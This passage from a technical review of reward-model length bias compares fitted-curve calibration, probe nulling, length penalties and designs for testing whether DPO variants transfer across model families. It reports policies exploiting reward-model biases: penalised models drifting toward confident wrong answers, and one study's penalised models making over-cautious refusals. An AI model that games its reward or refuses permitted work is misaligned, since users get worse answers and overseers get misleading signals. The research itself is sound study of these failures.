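The fixed penalty had no effect on Eurus, whose rewards run into the hundreds, because it subtracted only one point per 1,000 extra characters. It also gave OffsetBias, which had almost no length bias before, a clear bias towards short answers. The fitted curve brought all ten correlations close to zero with the same settings.

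Across 33 reward models, the fitted curve raised RewardBench accuracy by an average of 2.9 points, with changes ranging from −1.0 to +9.0. (The paper's headline figure of 3.1 also includes a fixed penalty.) Among the nine highest-ranked models, eight gained between 1.8 and 4.7 points and one lost 0.2. The fixed penalty alone raised accuracy by an average of 2.2 points, or 2.75 when Huang and colleagues first put all the models' rewards on the same scale. This rescaling therefore removes about three quarters of the curve's advantage over the fixed penalty.

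The correction most helped reward models with a strong length bias. On the hardest chat questions in RewardBench, the correlation between a model's preference for length and its gain in accuracy was 0.76. The benchmark probably exaggerates this benefit. Always picking the shorter answer would score about 90% on those questions and 60% overall, so any shift towards short answers raises accuracy on them. The average gain was largest when Huang and colleagues subtracted 1.4 times the fitted curve, rather than the curve itself.

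Results are more mixed when reward models are compared with human votes. Huang and colleagues used eight reward models to rank 184 language models and compared the rankings with Chatbot Arena's. Calibration increased agreement with the human votes for six reward models and reduced it for InternLM2-7B and BTRM-Qwen2-7B. It increased agreement with a length-adjusted version of the Arena ranking for all eight. Calibration can therefore move a reward model away from how people vote, because their votes also favour longer responses.

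To test the effect on policies, Huang and colleagues had two reward models label answers that Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it had written to UltraFeedback prompts. They then trained each policy with ordinary DPO. The table gives length-controlled win rates, with characters per answer in brackets.

| Policy and reward model | Before DPO | Uncorrected labels | Fixed penalty | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
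| Llama 3, FsfairX | 23.9% (1,967) | 41.8% (2,404) | 50.0% (1,989) | 51.4% (1,867) |
| Llama 3, GRM-sftreg | 23.9% (1,967) | 41.0% (2,438) | 48.4% (1,996) | 50.5% (1,858) |
| Gemma 2, FsfairX | 47.0% (1,521) | 62.8% (2,365) | 67.5% (1,491) | 69.5% (1,798) |
| Gemma 2, GRM-sftreg | 47.0% (1,521) | 63.2% (2,106) | 66.3% (1,426) | 70.5% (1,780) |

Correcting the labels with the fitted curve improved quality at equal length by 6.8 to 9.6 points on both policies, a large gain for a change that leaves the DPO loss alone. The fixed penalty achieved 42% to 85% of that gain. The effect on length varied more. With the fitted curve, Llama's answers ended about 5% shorter than before DPO, while Gemma's ended 17% to 18% longer. Both reward models were built on Llama 3 and favoured long answers, so the experiment does not test a reward model that favours short ones.

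### Removing a length direction from the activations

The method in *One Bias After Another*, probe nulling, also works on a finished reward model, but it changes the activations from which the model computes its reward. The length correction on mathematics problems goes as follows:

1. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct writes a concise correct answer to each problem, averaging 171 words, and expands it into a verbose one, averaging 477.
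2. The reward model reads both, and its final-layer activations $h$ go into two groups.
3. The difference between the group averages, scaled to length one, gives a verbosity direction $p$.
4. For every new answer, the method removes the part of $h$ that lies along $p$ and computes the reward from the rest.

If the reward is a weighted sum of the activations, $w^\top h$, as it usually is, the corrected reward is

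$$r_{\text{null}} = w^\top h - (p^\top h)(w^\top p).$$

The factor $w^\top p$ measures how strongly the reward depends on verbosity. It is positive for a model that rewards verbosity and negative for one that penalises it, so the same procedure can correct both.

This table shows each reward model before and after nulling. The first two columns give the percentage of mathematics problems on which the model scored the correct answer above an incorrect one of about 184 words. The last two give results on RewardBench 2, a broader benchmark that was not used to find the direction.

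| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer | RewardBench 2 accuracy | RewardBench 2, correlation of reward with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 | 26.4 → 24.2 | 0.611 → 0.067 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 | 69.8 → 69.0 | 0.465 → 0.496 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 | 85.4 → 85.4 | 0.296 → 0.305 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 | 79.8 → 77.9 | 0.369 → 0.441 |
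| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 | 89.4 → 89.5 | 0.267 → 0.305 |

On the mathematics problems, nulling narrowed the gap between concise and verbose answers on all five models, regardless of the direction of the bias. The gap shrank from 34 points to 1 for DeBERTa and from 25 to 6 for AllenAI-Llama-8B, but only from 7.5 to 5.5 for Skywork-Llama-8B, where the change was not significant. After the correction, DeBERTa picked the correct answer less than half the time for both concise and verbose answers. Its 83.7% accuracy before the correction had come from length, and it had little ability to judge correctness.

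Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by at most 2.2 points, so nulling did little general damage. The correlation between length and reward fell sharply for DeBERTa but rose for the other four models, significantly for AllenAI-Llama-8B. *One Bias After Another* treats the rise as expected, because these models had penalised verbosity in mathematics. On RewardBench 2, however, they already gave longer answers higher rewards before the correction. The longer answers may have been better, in which case there was nothing to correct. If they were not, a correction fitted to mathematics made the bias on other prompts slightly worse. Either way, a result on mathematics problems does not establish the direction of a reward model's length bias on other prompts.

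Removing one direction may also not be enough for a small model. After a single direction was removed, a classifier could hardly tell verbose from concise answers in AllenAI-Llama-8B (a score of 0.51, where 0.5 is chance), but it still scored 0.77 in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B.

### Which answers should the measurement use?

Both the fitted curve and probe nulling measure a reward model's bias before correcting it. *One Bias After Another* compares them on a common use of reward models, picking the best of 64 answers to the same prompt. The researchers used 293 AlpacaEval prompts to fit the curves and to find a new direction for each reward model by contrasting the longest and shortest answers. They then tested both methods on 512 other AlpacaEval prompts. Win rates are length-controlled and compare the corrected model's picks with the uncorrected model's, so 50% means no improvement.

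| Reward model | Correlation within prompts, uncorrected | After nulling | After curve | Win rate, nulling | Win rate, curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.005 | 0.048 | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | 0.041 | −0.228 | 51.8% | 51.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | 0.032 | −0.138 | 51.7% | 48.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | −0.099 | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | 0.087 | −0.065 | 51.5% | 50.1% |

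The fitted curve overcorrected four of the five models. Across all prompts, it cut the average size of the correlation from 0.316 to 0.037, as designed, but some prompts call for longer answers, and those answers also receive higher rewards. Suppose answers to one prompt have about 500 characters and a mean reward of 1, answers to another have about 1,500 characters and a mean reward of 3, and length doesn't affect reward within either prompt. A curve fitted to both rises by 2 points per 1,000 characters. Subtracting it would lower an answer's reward by 0.2 points for every extra 100 characters, even when comparing answers to the same prompt. Preference pairs also compare answers to the same prompt, so the curve could overcorrect labels for DPO in the same way.

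On GSM8K, where each model picked from 64 answers, nulling raised DeBERTa's accuracy from 32.8% to 36.4% and changed the other four models' accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Those four had almost no length bias among natural answers to the same problem, although they gave lower scores to answers that another model had deliberately expanded. Correcting with the fitted curve lowered AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9% and changed the others' by less than a point. As in the RewardBench results, correction helps mainly when the bias is strong.

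Measuring a reward model's length bias before correcting it seems to transfer better between reward models than assuming the bias's sign and size. A fixed penalty left Eurus uncorrected, overcorrected OffsetBias and would have worsened four of the five models on verbose mathematics answers. But the measurement has to match the intended use, so a developer should repeat it for each reward model and kind of prompt, comparing answers to the same prompt. This need not take much data, since Huang and colleagues got nearly the same average gain from 5% of RewardBench, about 150 pairs, as from half of it.

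Even when the association between reward and length is measured accurately, it is unclear how much of it to remove. The fitted curve, DIR and ODIN are all designed to remove all of it, which is wrong where longer answers are better or where the user asks for a short one. The response-conditioned model avoids part of this problem by learning when length matters, but only for prompts that state a length requirement. On AlpacaEval, nulling brought the correlation between AllenAI-Llama-8B's reward and length almost to zero, but the answers the corrected model picked won only 46.2% of comparisons against the uncorrected model's choices.

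## Can a length fix move the problem elsewhere?

A correction can remove a reward's dependence on length and still make the trained model worse, because other biases may remain. Reward models also tend to favour answers that sound confident or agree with the user, and these features can correlate with both length and quality. If extra words no longer earn reward, training may push the model towards sounding more confident instead. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) call this effect *Reward Bias Substitution* in their paper of the same name, and ask when researchers would notice it.

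Sounding confident is a likely way for a model to raise its reward when it can no longer do so by writing more. Reward models can score a hedged correct answer below a confident wrong one. An unsure model may also write more because it adds qualifications, so a length penalty adds to the pressure to drop them.

A length fix could also increase flattery. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers that eight models gave to Reddit users whom other users had judged to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the user's behaviour were on average 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjustment for the model and the post. This is only a correlation, and length was not reliably linked to the verdicts the same models gave when asked separately who was at fault.

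### Shorter answers and confident errors

In their main experiment, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on UltraFeedback prompts. The reward was the score from Skywork's Llama-based 8B reward model, minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They used four random seeds for each penalty strength. To measure confidence, they asked each model to answer 1,000 TriviaQA questions and state the probability that each answer was right.

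| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per answer | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy (multiple choice) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy (free answers) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Mean stated confidence on TriviaQA | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

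With the strongest penalty, TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 points while stated confidence rose by 4. Measuring only length and MMLU would have missed this, because answers were 17% shorter than without a penalty and MMLU accuracy held. The runs without a penalty stayed close to the starting model on both TriviaQA accuracy and stated confidence, so the penalty seems to have caused the damage, rather than preference training itself.

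Overconfidence, measured as the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, grew from 24 to 43 points. Falling accuracy accounts for 15 of the 19 added points, so the model mainly failed to become less confident as it got worse. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward model gave higher scores to the penalised models' more confident answers, so their explanation of the drop is plausible but unconfirmed. They also found no significant change in how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user questioned it, so the link between short answers and flattery had no visible effect here.

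The size of the damage is also uncertain. At the strongest penalty, the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy runs from 29% to 52%. With 1,000 questions, sampling error explains only about 3 points either way, so the standard deviation of accuracy across seeds must have been roughly 10 points.

The strongest penalty also removed more length than training had added, leaving answers 11% shorter than the starting model's. The weaker penalty returned answers to about their original length. Its effects on accuracy and confidence were small enough to be due to chance, although an experiment with four seeds could easily miss a moderate effect. The results are good evidence that a strong penalty can do hidden damage, but much weaker evidence against a penalty that only removes the length added by training.

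Other model families may develop a different flaw. As Lamparth and colleagues report, Miao and colleagues (2025) applied a fixed length penalty during PPO to Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. The win rate still fell late in training, which Miao and colleagues attributed to over-cautious refusals. They gave examples of these refusals but did not compare how often models refused with and without the penalty.

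### Scores on fixed answers

A benchmark for reward models, such as RewardBench, consists of answers collected in advance. A model in training writes new answers and shifts towards those with high rewards. A correction can therefore work on the benchmark's answers and fail on the model's own. The difference matters for R-DPO, because in 11 of the 12 penalised settings that Park and colleagues tested, length still explained 19% to 37% of the variance in implicit reward on the trained models' own answers.

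Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only on fixed answers can always distinguish a real fix from a substitution or an overcorrection. They keep the benchmark, reward model and correction the same and show that four different starting models lead to four different outcomes with identical benchmark scores.

A version of their construction with three features shows how. Suppose the reward of an answer is the sum of its length, its confidence and its quality, each measured in standard deviations from the starting model's average. Only quality matters to users. The correction subtracts length, which leaves confidence plus quality. If the features follow a normal distribution in the starting model's answers, the exact solution of the RLHF objective raises each feature's average by its covariance with the reward, divided by $\beta$. Removing length from the reward therefore changes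 the averages by

$$\text{change in confidence} = -\frac{\rho_{LC}}{\beta}, \qquad \text{change in quality} = -\frac{\rho_{LQ}}{\beta},$$

where $\rho_{LC}$ and $\rho_{LQ}$ are the correlations of length with confidence and with quality in the starting model's answers. With $\beta = 1$ and no correlation between confidence and quality, four starting models could give these results:

| Starting model | $\rho_{LC}$ | $\rho_{LQ}$ | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
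|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Real fix |
| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, but a new bias |
| C | −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Substitution |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Answers become shorter by one standard deviation in all four cases, so length does not distinguish the cases either. The benchmark's answers and their rewards, before and after the correction, are the same whichever model a developer trains. Knowing the true quality of every benchmark answer would not help, because the outcome depends on correlations in answers outside the benchmark.

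The theorem rules out a guarantee, but benchmark scores can still be useful predictors. Lamparth and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues (2025), who trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise. The rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and the quality of the resulting answers was 0.75 when the reward model picked the best of several answers and 0.61 when it trained a policy with PPO.

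There is also an exception if the fixed set of answers comes from the starting model. A researcher who knows $\beta$ can then estimate what each trained model would write by weighting each answer in proportion to $e^{r/\beta}$, once with the reward $r$ before the correction and once with the reward after it. The estimate is poor if training favours answers that the starting model almost never produces.

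Benchmarks based on rankings also miss changes in the scale of rewards. If a correction halves all the differences between rewards, every ranking stays the same, but training behaves as if $\beta$ had doubled. The model then stays closer to its starting point and may write shorter answers for that reason alone.

### What the trained models' answers can show

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that researchers can tell the four outcomes apart by training one model with the original reward and another with the corrected reward, then measuring quality and all the relevant biases in both models' answers. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by how these measurements differ between the two models.

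The theorem's assumptions are hard to meet in practice. Researchers need a measure of true quality that does not share the reward model's biases, and a list of the features that should not affect quality. These features must be distinct and able to vary separately. Length and the number of exclamation marks, for example, cannot vary fully separately, because a very short answer has no room for many exclamation marks. The theorem also assumes that rewards are bounded and that models reach the exact solution of the training objective, but real training runs stop short of it. Finally, the theorem compares averages, which would not reveal a correction that made half the answers too timid and the other half too bold.

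Even when these conditions hold, the result covers only the biases that were measured. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user). A model could pass all three tests and still have learned to overuse headings.

The negative theorem is less of a problem for most of the evidence on DPO methods than for reward-model benchmarks. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate is based on the trained model's own answers, so it can detect a fall in quality if the judge is reliable. But as a single number, it cannot distinguish outcome A from B, or C from D. A win rate can also hide an obvious flaw, as it did with SimPO's 15-token answers on HH.

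The positive result applies to any pair of DPO models, however the second one was trained. The proof of the negative theorem covers only corrections applied directly to a reward, including DPO's implicit reward. Lamparth and colleagues expect the same problem with methods that change the loss, such as R-DPO and SamPO, but do not prove it. SimPO is the hardest to fit into the framework, since nothing in its loss keeps the implicit reward bounded.

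### Two published corrections under selection

Lamparth and colleagues see the same gap in the best-of-64 comparison between the fitted curve of Huang and colleagues and the probe nulling of *One Bias After Another*. On AlpacaEval, as described earlier, the curve overcorrected among answers to the same prompt. On GSM8K it erred in the other direction. This table gives the average correlation between reward and length among answers to the same GSM8K problem:

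| Reward model | Uncorrected | After nulling | After curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.297 | −0.005 | 0.015 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.030 | 0.001 | 0.146 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.022 | −0.007 | 0.112 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −0.005 | −0.008 | 0.134 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −0.024 | −0.013 | 0.074 |

The curve helped DeBERTa, but it made the other four models favour longer solutions, which they had hardly done before. The likely cause is again that the curve mixes differences between prompts with differences between answers. If harder problems need longer solutions and receive lower rewards, the curve slopes downwards here, and subtracting it favours longer solutions.

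These tests show that a correction can succeed on one measure of length bias and fail on the one that matters for selection. They do not show that another bias replaced length bias, because Lamparth and colleagues did not measure any other bias in the selected answers. Nulling did better overall, but three of the researchers who ran the comparison, Fein, Lamparth and Kochenderfer, had also helped develop nulling. The research team used the curve at its standard strength and did not tune it for each reward model.

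### What 30 papers measured

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on reducing biases in preference training, including several of the length-control papers discussed earlier. None reported enough to show that a method had removed a bias without creating another.

Five of the methods lowered quality in at least one setting. For the fitted curve and probe nulling, this evidence comes from the best-of-64 tests. Another 12 papers measured the trained or selected answers and found better quality, but did not report changes in a stated list of other biases. The remaining 13 did not measure the change in quality on such answers. No paper in the survey measured confidence in the trained model's answers, although this is one of the features a length penalty seems most likely to change.

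Earlier work unsurprisingly falls short of the survey's standard, which is demanding and which its authors had only just proposed. The survey does not show that substitution is common. Many of the 12 methods with better quality may have worked as intended, but the evidence in their papers cannot rule out outcome B.

### A new base model writes different answers

The main consequence for transfer is that a correction is specific to a combination of reward model, starting model and data. Replacing Llama with Qwen as the starting model leaves the reward model's benchmark scores unchanged, but the correlations between length, confidence and quality may differ in the new model's answers. In the example above, those correlations determine whether the correction fixes the problem or replaces it with another. Lamparth and colleagues cite a related finding from RewardBench 2 that high benchmark scores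 did not carry over to PPO when the reward model and the policy had different origins.

The effect of a length correction also depends on the answers used to fit it, even if the starting model stays the same. In one simulation, Lamparth and colleagues used a reward that falls with length among short answers and rises with length among long ones. They fitted a straight-line length effect to each of two sets of answers whose average lengths differed by 1.5 standard deviations. The slope was 1.0 on the longer set and −1.4 on the shorter one. Subtracting the first effect penalised length and lowered quality by 0.10 after training, while subtracting the second rewarded length and raised quality by 0.14.

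A correction fitted on one model's answers therefore needs checking on the next model's answers, and for more than length. A developer could start by having the corrected reward model pick the best of several answers from the new model, which requires no training. But picking among answers changes a model's behaviour less than a long training run does, so finding no problems this way would not rule out problems after training.

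We still don't know how often a length fix that works on one base model would replace long answers with a different problem on another. The main experiment used one 3B policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and the accuracy and calibration results both rely on the same AI judge's grades of TriviaQA answers. The four starting models in the theorem are mathematical constructions. Training a second base model with the same reward and penalty would be the most direct test of whether the side effects transfer along with the shorter answers, but nobody in this work did that.

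## What experiment would show that a method transfers?

When a length-control method works on Llama but fails on Qwen, the preference pairs, settings or earlier post-training often differ as well as the model family. A factorial experiment separates these causes by training every combination of method, model family, model size and dataset. Testing DPO and three length-control methods on three families, two sizes and two datasets requires 48 combinations.

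Researchers should start from each model's base version and use the same SFT for all of them, with the same example conversations, number of epochs and chat format. Otherwise, differences in the developers' own post-training would look like effects of family. Some differences can remain after shared SFT, because pretraining data may already contain conversations. Researchers should therefore report each model's answer length after SFT. They should also train all models on the same preference pairs, because the dataset would change with the model if each model wrote its own answers.

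Few model families offer a wide range of comparable sizes. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) recommends at least five sizes covering a hundredfold range. Pythia meets this recommendation, with 16 models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters that all saw the same data in the same order. Qwen2.5 goes up to 72 billion, but its models differ in architecture and pretraining settings as well as size.

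Before the main runs, researchers choose one development model and reserve other families and sizes for testing. They need to hold out whole families because two sizes from one family usually share a tokeniser and much of their pretraining data. If they adjust a method after seeing its results on Qwen, Qwen becomes part of development, and they need to test the new version on a family they have not yet examined.

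### Frozen and retuned settings

The experiment needs two arms. In the frozen arm, researchers tune every method, including plain DPO, on the development model and use the same settings on all the other models. In the retuned arm, they tune every method again on each model, with the same number of training runs per method. They draw the settings at random from ranges fixed in advance, because a full grid would give SimPO, which has two hyperparameters, more runs than SamPO, which has one.

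For R-DPO, "frozen" could mean keeping $\alpha$ fixed or keeping the formula that sets it fixed, such as one that makes $\alpha$ inversely proportional to the spread of answer lengths. Fixing the formula is still a fair test if it needs no training runs on the new model. In the retuned arm, researchers should choose settings on separate validation prompts and then train again with new seeds, so that the final result does not come from a lucky search run.

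| Lead over DPO, frozen settings | Lead over DPO, retuned settings | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | The method and its settings transfer |
| Lost | Kept | The method transfers, but needs a new search |
| Kept | Lost | Tuning helped DPO more, or the search was noisy |
| Lost | Lost | The method does not transfer to this model |

### Transfer as a small interaction

Let $Y_{mk}$ be the score of model $k$ after training with method $m$. The method's gain over DPO on that model, and the difference between its gains on two models, are

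$$G_{mk} = Y_{mk} - Y_{\mathrm{DPO},k}, \qquad I_m = G_{m1} - G_{m2}.$$

$I_m$ is the interaction between method and model. A method transfers if $I_m$ is close to zero and the gain on the new model is still large enough to matter. Without the second condition, a method that did nothing on either model would pass. Researchers should apply this definition separately to answer length and to quality at equal length, and check the same runs for side effects such as overconfidence.

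To show that two gains are equivalent, researchers need to choose an equivalence margin $\delta$ in advance, the largest difference they would still count as "the same". A non-significant interaction is not enough, because a small, noisy experiment seldom produces a significant result. If the 90% confidence interval for $I_m$ lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$, they can claim equivalence at the 5% level. If it lies entirely outside that range, the gain has changed by more than the margin. Any other result is inconclusive. If a method gains 6 points on the development model and the margin is 3 points, equivalence would mean that at least half the gain remains.

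With many models and datasets, a mixed-effects model can estimate all the interactions together. For run $s$ of method $m$ on model $k$ from family $f$, trained on dataset $d$, it could be

$$Y_{mkds} = a_{kd} + \tau_m + \lambda_m\log_2\frac{N_k}{N_0} + b_{mf} + c_{mk} + h_{md} + \varepsilon_{mkds}.$$

Here $a_{kd}$ is DPO's expected score on that model and dataset, $\tau_m$ is the method's average gain at a reference size $N_0$, and $\lambda_m$ is the change in gain each time the number of parameters $N_k$ doubles. The terms $b_{mf}$, $c_{mk}$ and $h_{md}$ let the gain differ by family, individual model and dataset. The analysis treats them as random draws and estimates how widely they vary. The term $\varepsilon_{mkds}$ is noise between runs. For DPO, every term except $a_{kd}$ and the noise is zero.

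A small spread in $b_{mf}$ would be the best evidence that a gain carries over to a new family, but three families are too few to estimate that spread precisely. If the estimated standard deviation is 1 point, its 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 6.3 points. With so few families, researchers should report the gain for each one and avoid claims about families in general.

### An example from published scores

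The scores that Lu and colleagues published for Llama3-8B-Instruct and Tulu2-13B-SFT, discussed earlier, show how the calculation works. Each score is a length-controlled win rate on the same 805 prompts. If each is treated as an independent proportion $p$, the standard error of the interaction is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_{\text{4 scores}} \frac{p(1-p)}{805}}.$$

For R-DPO, the four proportions are 0.232, 0.274, 0.150 and 0.134, which give a standard error of 2.8 points. Seed variance adds to this. If repeated training runs had a standard deviation of 2 points, the four runs would add $4 \times 2^2 = 16$ to the squared standard error, raising the standard error to 4.9 points.

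| | R-DPO | SimPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over DPO on Llama3 (points) | 4.24 | 8.09 | 8.81 |
| Gain over DPO on Tulu2 (points) | −1.62 | −7.18 | 2.58 |
| Interaction (points) | 5.86 | 15.27 | 6.23 |
| Interaction divided by standard error, no seed variance | 2.1 | 5.6 | 2.2 |
| The same, with a seed deviation of 2 points | 1.2 | 3.2 | 1.3 |

A ratio above about 2 is significant at the 5% level. If seed variance is ignored, all three methods appear to work differently on the two models. When the assumed seed variance is included, only SimPO still appears to, and its settings also differed between the models. With seed variance included, R-DPO's 90% interval runs from about −2 to 14 points, so the data show neither a difference nor equivalence at any reasonable margin.

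These calculations are rough. They ignore the uncertainty added by the regression used to estimate a length-controlled win rate. They also treat the judge's outputs as plain wins and losses, although the judge gives probabilities, which vary less, and they treat the models' scores as independent, although all the models answer the same prompts and their scores tend to rise and fall together. These last two simplifications probably make the standard error too large. A better analysis would repeatedly resample the prompts, keeping all the models' answers to each prompt together, and refit the regression each time.

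The seed deviation of 2 points is an assumption. Using the 0.6 points found for iterative SamPO instead would give ratios of 1.9 for R-DPO, 5.1 for SimPO and 2.0 for SamPO. But the 0.6 estimate comes from only three runs, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 3.6 points. Other methods and models may also vary more between seeds.

The measurement scale also matters because the two models start from different levels. A gain of 3 points is a larger relative improvement at 15% than at 30%. On a log-odds scale without seed variance, SamPO's ratio falls from 2.2 to 1.4, while R-DPO's is 1.9 and SimPO's is 5.7. Researchers should therefore choose the scale before they see the results.

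### How many runs are enough?

Showing that two gains are the same takes more data than most papers collect. The standard error must be at most about $\delta/2.9$ to give an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the true interaction is zero. The next table gives the number of runs this requires for each method on each model, counting only seed variance.

| Seed deviation | Margin of 2 points | Margin of 3 points | Margin of 5 points |
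|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 points | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 point | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 points | 35 | 16 | 6 |

More seeds do not remove the error from using a limited set of prompts. In the R-DPO example, a standard error of 2.8 points would allow a margin no narrower than about 8 points, even if training were perfectly repeatable, which is too wide for gains of 4 to 9 points. Researchers need both repeated runs and more prompts, and they should run a small pilot to see which source of error is larger.

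They should also check that different seeds produce different runs. Li found that the software behind his comparison of methods on school mathematics never passed the seed to PyTorch's DistributedSampler, which orders the training examples. DPO on the 1.5B model scored exactly 51.18% with each of three seeds. After the fix, the scores were 49.58%, 49.43% and 48.22%. SimPO's original score of 43.44% was lucky, since three properly seeded runs averaged 38.67%. Li did not repeat the 7B runs, so the two seeds behind SimPO's apparent lead at that size amount to one run.

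A short test can catch this problem before the main experiment. Two different seeds should produce different training losses within a few steps, and repeating one seed should reproduce its losses, apart from small numerical differences. Papers should also state how they calculate the spread. Li's two DPO runs at 3B scored 16.45% and 12.43%, and the paper reports a standard deviation of 2.0 points. The usual sample estimate, which divides by one less than the number of runs, is 2.8 points.

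### Many methods, many tests

Testing many methods increases the chance that one will look better by luck. If 19 independent tests each have a 5% false-positive rate, there is a 62% chance of at least one false positive. Li compared 19 alternatives with DPO, using five runs of each, and applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. ORPO's lead over DPO had a p-value of 0.013, above the corrected threshold of 0.0026.

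The absence of a significant winner does not show that the alternatives are equivalent to DPO. Li states that the design had 80% power to detect a 1-point difference, which looks far too optimistic. With five runs per method and the corrected threshold, 80% power would require a difference of about 3.4 standard deviations, or 7 or 8 points of accuracy given DPO's standard deviation of 2.3 points. Li also reports that for 12 of the 20 methods, the final loss was identical across all five seeds, although every method's accuracy varied. These two findings are hard to reconcile, so the p-values also need caution.

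A researcher who tests a method on ten models and names those on which it passed the equivalence test needs to correct for multiple comparisons. No correction is needed if the claim is that the method transfers to every held-out model and it must pass the test on each one, because a single failure defeats the claim.

### Two designs to borrow from

Even a comparison of many methods can give each one an equal tuning budget. In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) compared 17 training algorithms in more than 3,500 runs. They tried three values of each of three hyperparameters, or 27 combinations per algorithm, and consulted the methods' developers about the choices. All runs started from 2B Gemma models fine-tuned for the task, which was either TL;DR summarisation or HH dialogue.

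In their results, the gap between DPO and IPO clearly depended on the dataset. With a 7B model as judge, both methods won 69% of comparisons with the SFT model on TL;DR, but on HH DPO won 69% and IPO 51%. With 200 prompts per score, this 18-point change in the gap has a standard error of about 7 under the same independence assumption. IPO's best learning rate was also ten times higher on HH than on TL;DR. Even with retuning on each dataset, the ranking was not stable.

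The study cannot show transfer between models, because it used one family at one size. It left out R-DPO and SimPO, and it doesn't report answer lengths or variation between seeds. Spangher and colleagues estimate that their judge was right about 70% of the time. If its errors were random, a true 10-point difference between two win rates would appear as 4 points, and the study could easily miss a real interaction.

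Canale's study covers the model sizes that this one lacks, although it does not concern length control. Canale preregistered the analysis and the decision rule, publishing both before seeing the results. In the main experiment, he applied one training recipe to Qwen2.5 base models from 0.5B to 72B and measured how much compute it took to correct unwanted behaviour, such as agreeing with a user's stated opinion. He fitted this compute as $N^{\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. An $\alpha$ of 1 means that the compute grows in proportion to model size.

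The decision rule used confidence intervals for $\alpha$, widened to account for several tests. If the whole interval was between 0.9 and 1.1, the cost grew at the same rate as size. If the whole interval was below 0.9, the cost grew more slowly than size, and if it was above 1.1, the cost grew faster. Any other result was "undetermined". For agreement with the user, the estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.89, but the result was undetermined because the interval ran from 0.52 to 1.27.

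Canale also shows the danger of running fewer seeds on the largest model to save money. He used three seeds at most sizes but only one at 72B, where the correction seemed much harder than at 32B. Two later runs at 72B reached the target after 128 to 256 examples, about as quickly as the 14B and 32B models, and the apparent rise in difficulty disappeared.

He then repeated part of the study on Qwen3 with the same code, data and decision rule. Both conclusions he tested held, although one depended on the smallest model. This replication is a good template for testing on a held-out family, but Qwen3 comes from the same developer as Qwen2.5, so a model from another developer would be a harder test.

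### A minimum design for a small laboratory

A small laboratory could compare DPO with two length-control methods on three model families, using one model of about 1B parameters and one of about 8B from each. One of the small models would serve as the development model. All six models would get the same SFT, then train on 10,000 preference pairs for one epoch. The laboratory would use only the small models to test a second dataset and to retune the settings.

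| Stage | Models | Methods | Settings or seeds | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning on the development model | 1 | 3 | 9 settings | 27 |
| Frozen settings, main dataset | 6 | 3 | 4 seeds | 72 |
| Frozen settings, second dataset | 3 small | 3 | 4 seeds | 36 |
| New search on held-out families | 2 small | 3 | 9 settings | 54 |
| Final runs with retuned settings | 2 small | 3 | 4 seeds | 24 |
| Total | | | | 213 |

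The experiment needs 213 preference runs, 36 of them on the larger models, plus six SFT runs. Lu and colleagues needed about 64 GPU-hours to train Llama3-8B on 50,000 pairs, so 10,000 pairs should take about 13. If a 1B model needs an eighth as many GPU-hours, all the preference training comes to about 740 GPU-hours, or about $2,200 at the $3 per GPU-hour that Li assumes.

Evaluation may cost more than training. Using 3,000 prompts for each of the 132 runs outside the searches requires almost 400,000 comparisons, so the laboratory would probably need an inexpensive judge model and a smaller sample of human judgements to check it.

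If the standard deviation across seeds is 1 point, this design would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in a method's effect between two models. It would therefore detect a failure as large as SimPO's on Tulu2. But it could only show that the effects are equal to within about 5 points, which is as large as many published gains. Averaging over the held-out models would narrow the interval but could hide a failure on one of them.

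With only two sizes, the experiment cannot detect a gain that peaks between them, and it does not test models above 8B. The second dataset and the new search use only small models, so the experiment cannot show whether the effect of either changes with size. Each model also goes through SFT only once, so the effects of an unusual SFT run would look like a property of the model. The results may not apply to developers who have each model write its own preference pairs, because every model here trains on the same fixed pairs.
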